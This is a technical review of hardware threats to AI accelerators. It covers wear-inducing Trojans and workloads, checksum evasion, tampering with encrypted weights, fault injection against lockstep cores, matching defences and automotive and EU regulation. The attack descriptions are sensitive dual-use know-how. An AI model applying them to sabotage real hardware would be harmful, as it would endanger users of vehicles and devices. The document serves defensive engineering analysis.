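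### Swapping the inputs of an adder

An attacker can produce uneven wear without changing the voltage. In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, Heidary and Joardar (2026) exploit the fact that the order of the numbers in a sum does not matter. A multiplier contains many full adders, small circuits that add three bits. If the bits are 1, 1 and 0, the answer is 2 in any order. But each input leads to different transistors, so swapping two wires can give a PMOS transistor a 0, which stresses it, instead of a 1.

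Some signals in a multiplier are 0 more often than others. The attacker, an untrusted factory or a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, connects these signals so that they stress transistors in the slowest paths. This is a hardware Trojan with no added circuit and no trigger except wear. A new chip passes its tests because every answer is correct and on time. A formal proof that compares only the logic of the original and altered designs would not reveal the change either.

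Heidary and Joardar simulated two types of 8-bit multiplier for a 22-nanometre manufacturing process. In an array multiplier, which adds its partial results row by row, rewiring every adder on the slowest path added 16 per cent to the delay after one year and 29 per cent after four, on top of natural ageing. In a Wallace tree, which adds them in parallel groups, the same change added 29 and 48 per cent. Rewiring only the most vulnerable quarter of those adders still added 10 per cent in the array multiplier and 19 per cent in the Wallace tree after four years.

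They then assumed a margin that covered the worst natural ageing over four years, and counted how many of all possible input pairs would give a late result. In the 8-bit array multiplier, the share reached 3 per cent after four years if the attacker had rewired only the slowest path, and 16 per cent if they had rewired every adder. Most multiplications do not use the slowest path, so an attacker who wants many errors has to alter many paths. In a 16-bit multiplier with every adder rewired, the share was 35 per cent.

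The networks' accuracy barely changed in the early years, while the margin absorbed the extra delay. It then fell steadily. With 8-bit multipliers and every adder rewired, the average loss after four years was 38 per cent. Darknet, an image classifier, lost 55 per cent, and BERT, a language model that sorted sentences into two classes, lost 15 per cent. The largest loss in the detailed results is 62 per cent, for the image classifier VGG11 with 16-bit multipliers, though the abstract gives 64 per cent.

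Heidary and Joardar also simulated two earlier wear-based Trojans, which Tseng and colleagues proposed in 2017 and Shiyanovskii and colleagues in 2010:

| Attack | Change to the chip | Late results after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Every adder rewired | Swapped wires | 16% |
| Tseng and colleagues | Added circuits that speed up ageing in one part and slow it in another | 7% |
| Slowest path rewired | Swapped wires | 3% |
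| Shiyanovskii and colleagues | Altered manufacturing process that raises threshold voltages | 2% |

The new attack causes the most errors in its most extensive form, which is also the easiest to find by inspection. Its main advantage is that it needs no extra circuits or changes to the manufacturing process. All the figures come from simulations that model only NBTI, and nobody has yet reported a chip that failed this way.

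### A program that wears out one path

A workload can damage even an unaltered chip. Karimi and colleagues simulated a program that slowed one stage of an OpenSPARC processor by 10.92 per cent in a month, enough to use up a typical timing margin and make the processor fail.

*Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (Mashburn, Knechtel and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to make a processor give wrong answers rather than break down. The paper studies the floating-point unit of a general-purpose RISC-V processor, not an accelerator. The attacking program needs no special privileges and repeats ordinary arithmetic with numbers chosen to keep certain transistors switched on. But the attacker needs the processor's detailed circuit design and timing, which are easier to get for open-source hardware.

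In simulation, the strongest version wore out a path of 25 gates 7.1 times as fast as standard test programs did on average. At that rate, a path designed to last five years would fail in about eight months. By the sixth-root rule, a path that wears out 7.1 times as fast has only about 39 per cent more damage at any given age (7.1^(1/6) ≈ 1.39). A separate timing analysis found the path 13 per cent slower after two years, which exceeds the assumed margin of 10 per cent. In one calculation, the late signal raised the exponent by 26, which made the result about 67 million times too large.

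Mashburn and colleagues suggest that an attacker could wear out a car's NPU in the same way, but they did not test this. The attack seems plausible if the NPU runs other people's models, because the attacker could then choose both weights and inputs. An attacker would have much less control if the NPU ran only its manufacturer's network.

### What a worn chip can prove

Suppose that an accelerator starts making mistakes after three years. An investigator could look at where the wear is, which other chips have it and what the chip has been running. Each cause should leave a different pattern:

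| Cause | Likely location of wear | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The busiest and hottest parts | All, roughly in line with use |
| Voltage-control error | Circuits most sensitive to voltage | Those with the faulty software or settings |
| Rewired adders | The same adders in every altered multiplier | All chips made from the altered design |
| Wearing program | One path and its neighbours | Those that ran the program |

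Concentrated wear is suspicious but does not prove an attack, as Intel's clock circuit shows. The pattern of errors may be more informative. When Mashburn and colleagues simulated a chip with heavy, uniform ageing, the sign bit, the exponent and half of the mantissa were wrong in one calculation. Targeted wear changed far fewer bits.

Workload records would help identify a program that wears out the chip, but ordinary logs record which programs ran, not the numbers they multiplied. The attack would also be hard to detect from its power use, which was about the same as that of normal software. Legitimate heavy use can look suspicious. For example, one standard test program aged the path 3.39 times as fast as the average, almost half the rate of the strongest attack.

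The wear can serve as a record of which signals stayed at 0 or 1 for long periods. Drewes, Althoff and Weng (2023), in *Pentimento*, measured slight changes in the speed of circuits in cloud FPGAs and recovered data that earlier users had removed. An investigator could use the same method, but the evidence fades as transistors recover, and an attacker who stops the program early may erase part of it.

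Investigators can compare a worn chip with identical chips to tell whether a bad workload or a bad design caused the wear. If an identical chip with a different workload has the same wear, the workload is probably not the cause. However, *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) notes that an untrustworthy factory leaves no clean chip for comparison. Investigators would then have to compare the chip's ageing with a simulation of the original design.

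Swapped wires are better evidence because they do not fade, but they can have an innocent explanation. Wu and Marculescu swapped equivalent wires to slow ageing, and recovered an average of 56 per cent of the performance otherwise lost to NBTI. An investigator therefore has to check whether the swaps increase stress on the slowest paths. If a full adder's six possible input orders were chosen at random, ten adders would all have the most harmful one about once in 60 million cases (6¹⁰), but design software does not choose at random, and an order that makes a new chip faster could also make it age faster. For a strong case, the investigator would need to show that the software, given the original design, produces wiring different from the chip's.

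None of this evidence can show intent if the same act could be either a mistake or deliberate. Karimi and colleagues describe a manufacturer that sends out an update to wear out old devices and sell new ones. An honest error in the voltage settings would cause the same wear, so investigators would have to determine intent from the company's records and staff. Karimi and colleagues also describe a phone owner who wears out a scratched phone to get a replacement under warranty. The owner has the best access to the phone's workload records and a reason to delete them.

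### Measuring and spreading the wear

An ageing sensor can warn of failure before the cause is known. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates whose signal circulates more slowly as the gates wear. A timing monitor raises an alarm when the delay on a real path comes too close to the clock limit. Both detect accidental and deliberate ageing, but only if they age along with the threatened path. Mashburn and colleagues point out that designers usually monitor only the most critical paths, so an attacker can target another. A ring oscillator elsewhere on the chip would also miss wear in a few rewired adders.

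*Non-interfering On-line and In-field SoC Testing* (2024) explains that timing measurements can miss one kind of ageing, the breakdown of a transistor's insulation. Detecting the breakdown requires switching every testable signal and comparing the result with a reference value.

Adaptive clocking slows the chip when a sensor raises an alarm, which gives late signals more time, whatever caused the delay. If a path needs 25 per cent longer than the clock allows, a camera that processed 30 images a second can still process 24 correctly. An attacker may therefore still slow the device, but not make its output wrong. Raising the voltage speeds up worn transistors, but it uses more power and produces heat, which accelerates further ageing.

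Workload rotation spreads wear over several units. Tiwari and Torrellas's *Facelift* assigns programs to processor cores according to the cores' age and changes the voltage at key times. Rotation would slow the damage that a wear-inducing program does to any one core, though it would expose more cores to it. Rotation does little against rewired adders if every unit has the same flaw. The same limit applies to a method that Kundu and colleagues describe, in which an accelerator switches off its faulty processing elements and continues with the rest.

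Designers can also even out wear inside a unit. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations*, use the fact that (−100) × (−1) equals 100 × 1. The two versions stress different transistors, so a small circuit picks the one that puts less stress on the most worn transistors. In simulations that included manufacturing differences, three such circuits extended the average lifetime of an 8-bit multiplier by 57 per cent and increased its area by 4.4 per cent. For on-chip weight memory, *DNN-Life* (2021) randomly inverts bits before storing them and restores them when the accelerator reads them. Both methods target ordinary ageing, but they would probably also make it harder for a program to keep a chosen transistor under stress.

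An inspector with pictures of a chip's wiring and a trustworthy layout should be able to find swapped wires by comparing the two. A dishonest supplier's layout would already contain the swaps, so the comparison would not reveal them. Pictures can also miss other changes. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) studies Trojans that replace logic cells with others that look similar under an electron microscope.

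Buyers could instead age a few sample chips on purpose. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020), Surabhi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues combined ageing with an overly fast clock and compared the resulting errors with those expected from a clean chip. In simulations of Trust-Hub test circuits, the method's detection accuracy was above 99 per cent. The study predates the adder attack, but the method is well suited to detecting it because the rewired adders age too fast. The test would also reveal a design that had too little margin by accident, before the buyer installed thousands of the chips.

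## Which defences work against both accidents and attacks

A slower clock gives a worn circuit more time, whatever caused the wear. Few defences carry over from accidents to attacks so easily, because an attacker looks for the errors that a defence misses. The threats also differ in what a defender has to ensure:

| Threat | What the defender has to ensure |
|---|---|
| Neutrons, ageing and defective chips | Harmful errors are rare enough |
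| Compiler errors | The compiled model behaves like the original |
| Rowhammer, glitches and pulses | An attacker cannot find a harmful error that goes unnoticed |
| Power and electromagnetic measurement | The signals reveal nothing useful |
| Hardware Trojans | The chip contains only the intended circuit |
| Crafted inputs | Correct arithmetic leads to a correct decision |

### Checksums and keyed tags

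A linear checksum combines bits with the operation XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Let c(x) be the k-bit checksum of the data x, and let e be the error pattern, with a 1 for every flipped bit. The corrupted data are x ⊕ e, and because the checksum is linear,

c(x ⊕ e) = c(x) ⊕ c(e)

The checksum therefore stays the same exactly when c(e) is zero. If the data have n bits and every checksum is equally common, 2^(n − k) of the 2^n possible patterns have a checksum of zero. The chance that the checksum misses a random pattern is

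2^(n − k) / 2^n = 2^−k

An error-detecting code with k check bits misses about one in 2^k errors that scramble many bits, or about one in 4.3 billion for k = 32. For one or two flipped bits, the detection rate depends on the code, and good codes catch all such errors.

The condition c(e) = 0 does not depend on the data, so anyone who knows the code can work out in advance an error pattern that the code always misses. Suppose the checksum is the XOR of all the 32-bit weights in a network. Flipping the sign bits of any two weights flips the top bit of the checksum twice, so the checksum stays the same. Galil and colleagues wrecked ResNet-50 with only two well-chosen sign flips.

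An attacker who can flip any of 33 bits can evade a 32-bit linear checksum, however well it is designed. There are 2^33 ways to choose which bits to flip but only 2^32 possible changes to the checksum, so at least two choices must change it in the same way. Flipping only the bits that are in exactly one of those two choices leaves the checksum unchanged. Not every such combination does serious harm, but an attacker with many bits to choose from has many combinations to try.

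ECC is linear too, and in a typical code, four well-placed bit flips turn one valid word into another. This explains the silent error in the GPUThor tests, where three bits flipped and ECC flipped the fourth while trying to correct the word.

An authentication tag also has k bits, but the chip calculates it with a secret key, so someone without the key can only guess the tag for altered data. According to *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators*, the chance of catching a change is at least 1 − 2^−k.

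| 32-bit check | Chance of missing a random scramble | Chance of missing a chosen error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear checksum | 1 in 4.3 billion | Certain |
| Keyed tag | 1 in 4.3 billion | 1 in 4.3 billion per attempt |

If the device lets an attacker keep trying, the chance of a successful forgery grows with each attempt. At 1,000 attempts a second, forging a 32-bit tag would take about 50 days on average, and forging a 64-bit tag about 585 million years. A device with short tags therefore has to limit the number of failed attempts it allows.

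### Protecting weights outside the chip

Tags are most useful on data that leave the chip. Lee and colleagues explain that someone who attaches a probe to the memory bus can read and change the data, and see each request's address and whether it is a read or a write. An attacker can also remove a DRAM chip and read it in another machine, because DRAM cells hold their charge for a while without power. Putting the memory in the same package as the processor removes the exposed bus.

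Encryption hides the data from a probe. In the usual method, counter mode, the chip encrypts a block's address and version number with a secret key. The result is a pad of random-looking bits, which the chip XORs with the data. It can prepare the pad while it waits for the data to arrive, so decryption adds little delay. But encryption alone does not prevent tampering, as the weight +5 shows:

| | Bits | Value |
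|---|---|---|
| Weight | 00000101 | 5 |
| Pad | 10110010 | |
| Encrypted weight in memory | 10110111 | |
| After an attacker flips the top bit | 00110111 | |
| Decrypted weight | 10000101 | −123 |

The attacker did not need to know the key, the pad or the weight, so a design that uses counter mode also needs tags. The tag has to cover the version number, which rises with every write. Otherwise an attacker could copy a block and its tag and put both back later, and the chip would accept the old data as current.

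Tags take up memory traffic. One 8-byte tag for every 64-byte block adds 12.5 per cent, and protection designed for general-purpose processors also stores version numbers and a tree of further check values outside the chip. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*, simulated several schemes on 13 networks. The table shows the average overheads for an accelerator modelled on the NPU in a Samsung phone chip:

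| Scheme | Extra memory traffic | Slowdown | Extra energy for memory access |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose protection, 64-byte blocks | 28.3% | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| Version numbers calculated on the chip, 64-byte blocks | 12.6% | 11.0% | 12.9% |
| One combined tag per layer | 0.03% | Negligible | Under 1.6% |

Xuan and colleagues propose the last scheme, which XORs the tags of all the blocks in a layer and stores only the result. XOR gives the same answer in any order, so an attacker could swap two blocks unnoticed if the tags depended only on the data. Each tag therefore also covers the block's position.

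Using a combined tag delays the check. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* describes a similar design, in which the accelerator starts calculating as soon as data arrive, checks the combined tag at the end of the layer and discards the results if the tag is wrong. If a single tag covers all the weights, the check finishes only at the end of the inference, so the device must not act on the answer before then. The paper reports 91.2 per cent less tag traffic and 50.2 per cent better performance compared with other protected designs, rather than with an unprotected accelerator.

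Encryption can also be a bottleneck. A compact encryption circuit in these studies takes 11 clock cycles to process 16 bytes. At that rate, decrypting the 25.6 million bytes of an 8-bit ResNet-50 would take about 17.6 million cycles, while an accelerator with 2,048 multipliers needs only about 1.8 million for the multiplications. A faster circuit can process 16 bytes per cycle but needs 78,800 logic gates instead of 9,200.

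Xuan and colleagues try to avoid the larger circuit by using one pad for several 16-byte parts of a block. Using it unchanged would be unsafe because networks contain many zeros, and encrypting zeros leaves the pad itself in memory. They therefore XOR the pad with a different combination of round keys for each part. (Round keys are intermediate keys that the cipher derives from the main key.)

This shortcut appears to create a new weakness. If two parts both contain zeros, XORing their encrypted versions cancels the shared pad and leaves only a combination of round keys. That combination can be a single round key, which is enough to calculate the main key in the common 128-bit version of the cipher. The paper's security argument covers each pad separately but not this case. The traffic figures do not depend on the shortcut, so the combined tag is still useful with a conventional encryption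 circuit.

Both papers assume the chip is trustworthy, so neither covers glitches, Trojans or side channels. Both also exclude crafted inputs. A tag proves that memory returned what the chip stored, but not that the chip stored the right number. If a glitch turns a product of 80 into 16, the chip calculates a valid tag for 16. A tag also does not catch compiler errors, because they corrupt the weights before the first tag is calculated.

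### Checking the arithmetic against a chosen error

Gnad and colleagues tested matrix checksums and clipping only with neutrons, which do not aim. Matrix checksums are linear, so they have the weakness derived above. In this example, the wrong product has the same row and column sums as the correct one:

| | Correct product | Wrong product | Sum in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 19, 22 | 27, 14 | 41 |
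| **Row 2** | 43, 50 | 35, 58 | 93 |
| **Column 1** | 19, 43 | 27, 35 | 62 |
| **Column 2** | 22, 50 | 14, 58 | 72 |

An attacker with a laser would struggle to change four results by exactly the right amounts, but could more easily change one weight before the calculation begins. The accelerator then uses the wrong weight for both the product and the expected sums, so the two agree. Calculating the sums of the weights in advance and storing them with a tag would let the accelerator detect the changed weight.

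In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed a randomised check that is harder to fool. The chip multiplies the entries in each row by random numbers before adding them. In row 1 of the example, the errors are +8 and −8, which cancel in an ordinary sum. With random numbers of 3 and 7, the sum changes by 3 × 8 − 7 × 8 = −32, so the check detects them. If the random numbers have 32 bits and the sums are exact, a wrong product passes with a probability of at most 2^−32. For two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the check takes about three million multiplications, or 0.3 per cent of the number needed to multiply the matrices.

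This check protects multiplication against both accidents and attacks, roughly as a keyed tag protects memory, provided that the chip picks the numbers after the product is complete and the attacker cannot predict them. It does not cover ReLU, and the circuit that performs it can also be attacked.

Clipping would probably have limited the effect of GPUHammer's damaging flips on later layers. It should help much less against an attacker who causes several moderate errors instead of one large one.

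Some studies claim more than they test. *AFarePart* says its fault model covers attacks as well as accidents, but simulates only random flips in the lowest four bits of 16-bit numbers. Such flips can change a number by at most 15 steps, while an attacker who flipped the top bit would change it by 32,768.

### Duplicate cores under attack

Cars provide the best evidence on whether safety mechanisms stop attackers. ASIL-D is the strictest of the four integrity levels in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Chips for this level often contain two processor cores in lockstep, where both run the same program and a circuit compares their results. According to the conference talk abstract *Automotive microcontrollers. Safety != Security* on InfoconDB, many people assumed that lockstep would also prevent fault injection, although the ASIL-D requirements do not mention security.

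In 2017, Wiersma and Pareja attacked two ASIL-D microcontrollers, first in a laboratory setup and then more realistically, through their debugging interfaces. They concluded that the safety mechanisms did not adequately protect either chip. Each setup took about a week to prepare, and they could then repeat the attack in less than an hour. Neither chip was an accelerator, but processors like these often control what an embedded accelerator runs.

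Similar mechanisms worked very well against radiation. The *Trikarenos* study exposed an experimental chip with three cores in lockstep to neutrons and protons. A circuit that regularly reads the ECC-protected memory and repairs single bit flips corrected every fault there, and the third core let the chip correct errors in the other two.

The difference probably arises because an attacker can disturb both cores at once with a voltage glitch, and can keep trying. Two cores rarely suffer the same random error at the same moment. Even if a glitch makes each core independently skip a certain instruction only 1 per cent of the time, both will skip it about once in 10,000 attempts, which takes about 17 minutes at ten attempts a second. An attacker can also aim at a part of the chip that has no duplicate.

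Fault injection can bypass a signature check too. *Fuzzy Fault Injection Attacks Against Secure Automotive Bootloaders* (Pozzobon, Weiss and colleagues, 2023) reports that electromagnetic pulses made control units from Volkswagen and BMW run unsigned software. Pulses with random settings succeeded only nine times in about 10.3 million attempts on one unit, but one success is enough to take control. The units stored new software before checking its signature, and Pozzobon and colleagues recommend changing this update process.

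Cryptography therefore moves the weak point to the tag comparison. The chance of forging a 64-bit tag is negligible, but the comparison gives a single yes or no, and a fault may change that result or make the processor skip the comparison. Designers can repeat such decisions at different times and have the device refuse by default.

They can also look for single points of failure before manufacture. CEA-List's *Analyzing robustness of secure systems against fault injection attacks* describes an analysis method, developed with Graz University of Technology, that demonstrated the robustness of a processor and its boot code. This approach is better than random testing for assessing resistance to attacks because it searches for the worst fault.

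### Which defence works where

The table collects results on individual defences. "Stops" means that a defence caught every attempt in a test, or that it catches every change unless someone guesses a tag, which is unlikely.

| Defence | Threat | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | Neutron flips in memory | Reduces | Gnad and colleagues |
| ECC | Faulty multiplication | No effect | Gnad and colleagues |
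| ECC | Rowhammer | Reduces | Lin and colleagues |
| Matrix checksums | Neutron errors in arithmetic | Reduces | Gnad and colleagues |
| Clipping | Neutron errors | Reduces | Gnad and colleagues |
| Clipping | Wrong values within the normal range | No effect | Meta |
| Cores in lockstep | Particle errors in the processor | Reduces | *Trikarenos* |
| Cores in lockstep | Deliberate faults | Reduces at most | Wiersma and Pareja |
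| Memory tags | Changes to data on the bus | Stops | *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* |
| Memory tags | Power measurement | No effect | Xuan and colleagues |
| Memory tags | Crafted inputs | No effect | Xuan and colleagues |
| Memory tags | Trojan that replaces weights inside the chip | No effect | Warnecke and colleagues |
| Encryption circuit used as a fault sensor | Deliberate faults | Stops | Maji and colleagues |
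| Masking | Recovery of weights or inputs from power use | Reduces | Meyers |
| Masking | Recovery of the architecture from power use | No effect | Gupta and colleagues |
| Comparison with a reference | Compiler errors | Reduces | Wen and colleagues |
| Comparison with a reference | Trojan that waits for the fifth inference | No effect | Ahmed and colleagues |
| Timing monitors on critical paths | Program that wears out a path | Reduces | Mashburn and colleagues |

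Some of the "no effect" entries are inferred from what the defence covers, not from an experiment. For example, Xuan and colleagues excluded power leakage rather than measuring it, and a tag does not change how much power a multiplication uses.

ECC, memory tags and fault sensors are the strongest candidates for defending against both accidents and attacks. ECC corrects the small errors that accidents usually cause, memory tags detect larger changes to memory, whether accidental or deliberate, and fault sensors cover the part of the chip that the other two do not. None of them helps if the model was already wrong or malicious when it reached the device.

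### Defences that get in each other's way

Adding defences does not always make a device safer. A tag check flags every bit flip as tampering, so it can stop the device over a flip that would not have affected its answer. The chip should therefore repair single flips with ECC before checking the tag. But even ECC turns some wrong answers into crashes, which an attacker can provoke.

Duplicate circuits can make it easier for an attacker to learn a secret from power measurements. If two copies process the same secret at the same moment, the part of the signal that depends on the secret doubles. When the signal is weak and other noise stays the same, the attacker needs only about a quarter as many measurements. Masking each copy with different random numbers would help, but it would double the already high overhead of masking.

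An alarm that detects changes to the weights can also leak them. The attack by Hector and colleagues forces a bit of a weight to 1 and watches for a change in the output. It needs many inputs because many errors don't change the output. But if the device checks a tag on unencrypted weights and visibly reports every mismatch, a single input could be enough, because an alarm shows that the bit was 0 and no alarm shows that it was 1. Encrypting the weights in memory prevents this, because the attacker then learns only a bit of the encrypted data.

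The right response to an alarm depends on the product. A smart card can erase its key or lock itself after a few errors, but a car needs a simpler backup that can bring it to a safe stop.

### How the rules divide the field

Vehicle standards treat accidents and attacks separately. ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures and design mistakes, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity. UN Regulation No. 155 requires a cybersecurity risk assessment before a new type of vehicle can be approved. The two fields use similar tests for different purposes. According to *Fault Injection Analysis for Automotive Safety and Security*, a presentation by a maker of simulation tools, ISO 26262 recommends simulating faults to check safety mechanisms. Engineers usually model an accident as a single bit flip and an attack as several at once.

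The cybersecurity standard can make hardware attacks look unimportant. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, examined its three example methods for rating how feasible an attack is. One method looks only at the route, and rates every attack that requires physical access "very low". Another multiplies four scores:

E = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

Physical access scores 0.20, and the other factors are at most 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so E cannot exceed 0.91. The method rates anything up to 1.05 "very low". An open debugging port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet therefore gets the same rating as a key inside a well-protected chip.

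The third method adds points for time, expertise, secret knowledge, access and equipment. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, and 25 or more means very low. Its results vary enormously, as this illustration with the standard's point values shows. It assumes that the attack needs no secret knowledge:

| Attack with specialised equipment | Time | Expertise | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
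|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published method, car's owner | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 8 | High |
| Published method, stranger with little time | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 18 | Medium |
| No published method, car's owner | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |

Breier and Hou propose treating a design as vulnerable to hardware attacks until its maker has evidence that it resists them. They do not suggest testing every part against every attack, which would cost too much. Of the ten published attacks on car components that they reviewed, seven used a debugging, programming, startup, diagnostic or update function, and only four targeted a cryptographic calculation. Closing debugging ports is therefore a sensible first step, before spending money on masking.

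Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, makes a similar division. Its fourth paragraph covers errors and faults, and names technical redundancy, such as backups, as one way to withstand them. The fifth covers attempts by unauthorised people to change a system's use, outputs or performance. Its examples include poisoned training data and adversarial inputs but no hardware attacks, although the general wording seems broad enough to cover them. As the lockstep results show, a second processor added to satisfy the fourth paragraph may not satisfy the fifth.

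Article 15 does not apply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in education or law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 15.

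The article will not cover every embedded accelerator. The July amendment left machinery mainly to its own safety law, and the Act already treated cars similarly. Manufacturers may also keep selling a model that was on the market before the deadline, unless they significantly change its design. Hardware with weak protection could therefore remain on sale for years.

### Joint or separate analysis

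Feng and colleagues argue for analysing safety and security together, because separate assessments can miss how a fault in one part of a robot leads to danger in another. They cite ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on functional safety and AI, as a sign that standards bodies are bringing the fields closer together. The conflicts between defences support their argument. A safety team might add a second core without considering power leakage, and a security team might add a lock that disables a car's brake assistant.

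Evaluating a defence against accidents takes different evidence from evaluating it against attacks. Engineers can estimate how often neutrons will cause a harmful error and add that rate to the rate for worn parts. They can't add the likelihood of an attack, because it depends on what the attacker wants and can change suddenly when someone publishes a method. A combined score could also hide a fault that rarely happens by accident but that an attacker could reproduce in less than an hour.

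The most convincing arrangement is for the safety and security teams to analyse the threats separately but review every design change together. The safety team would work out how often a mechanism fails by chance, and the security team would look for a way an attacker could make it fail. Both teams would have to approve what the device does when the mechanism raises an alarm.
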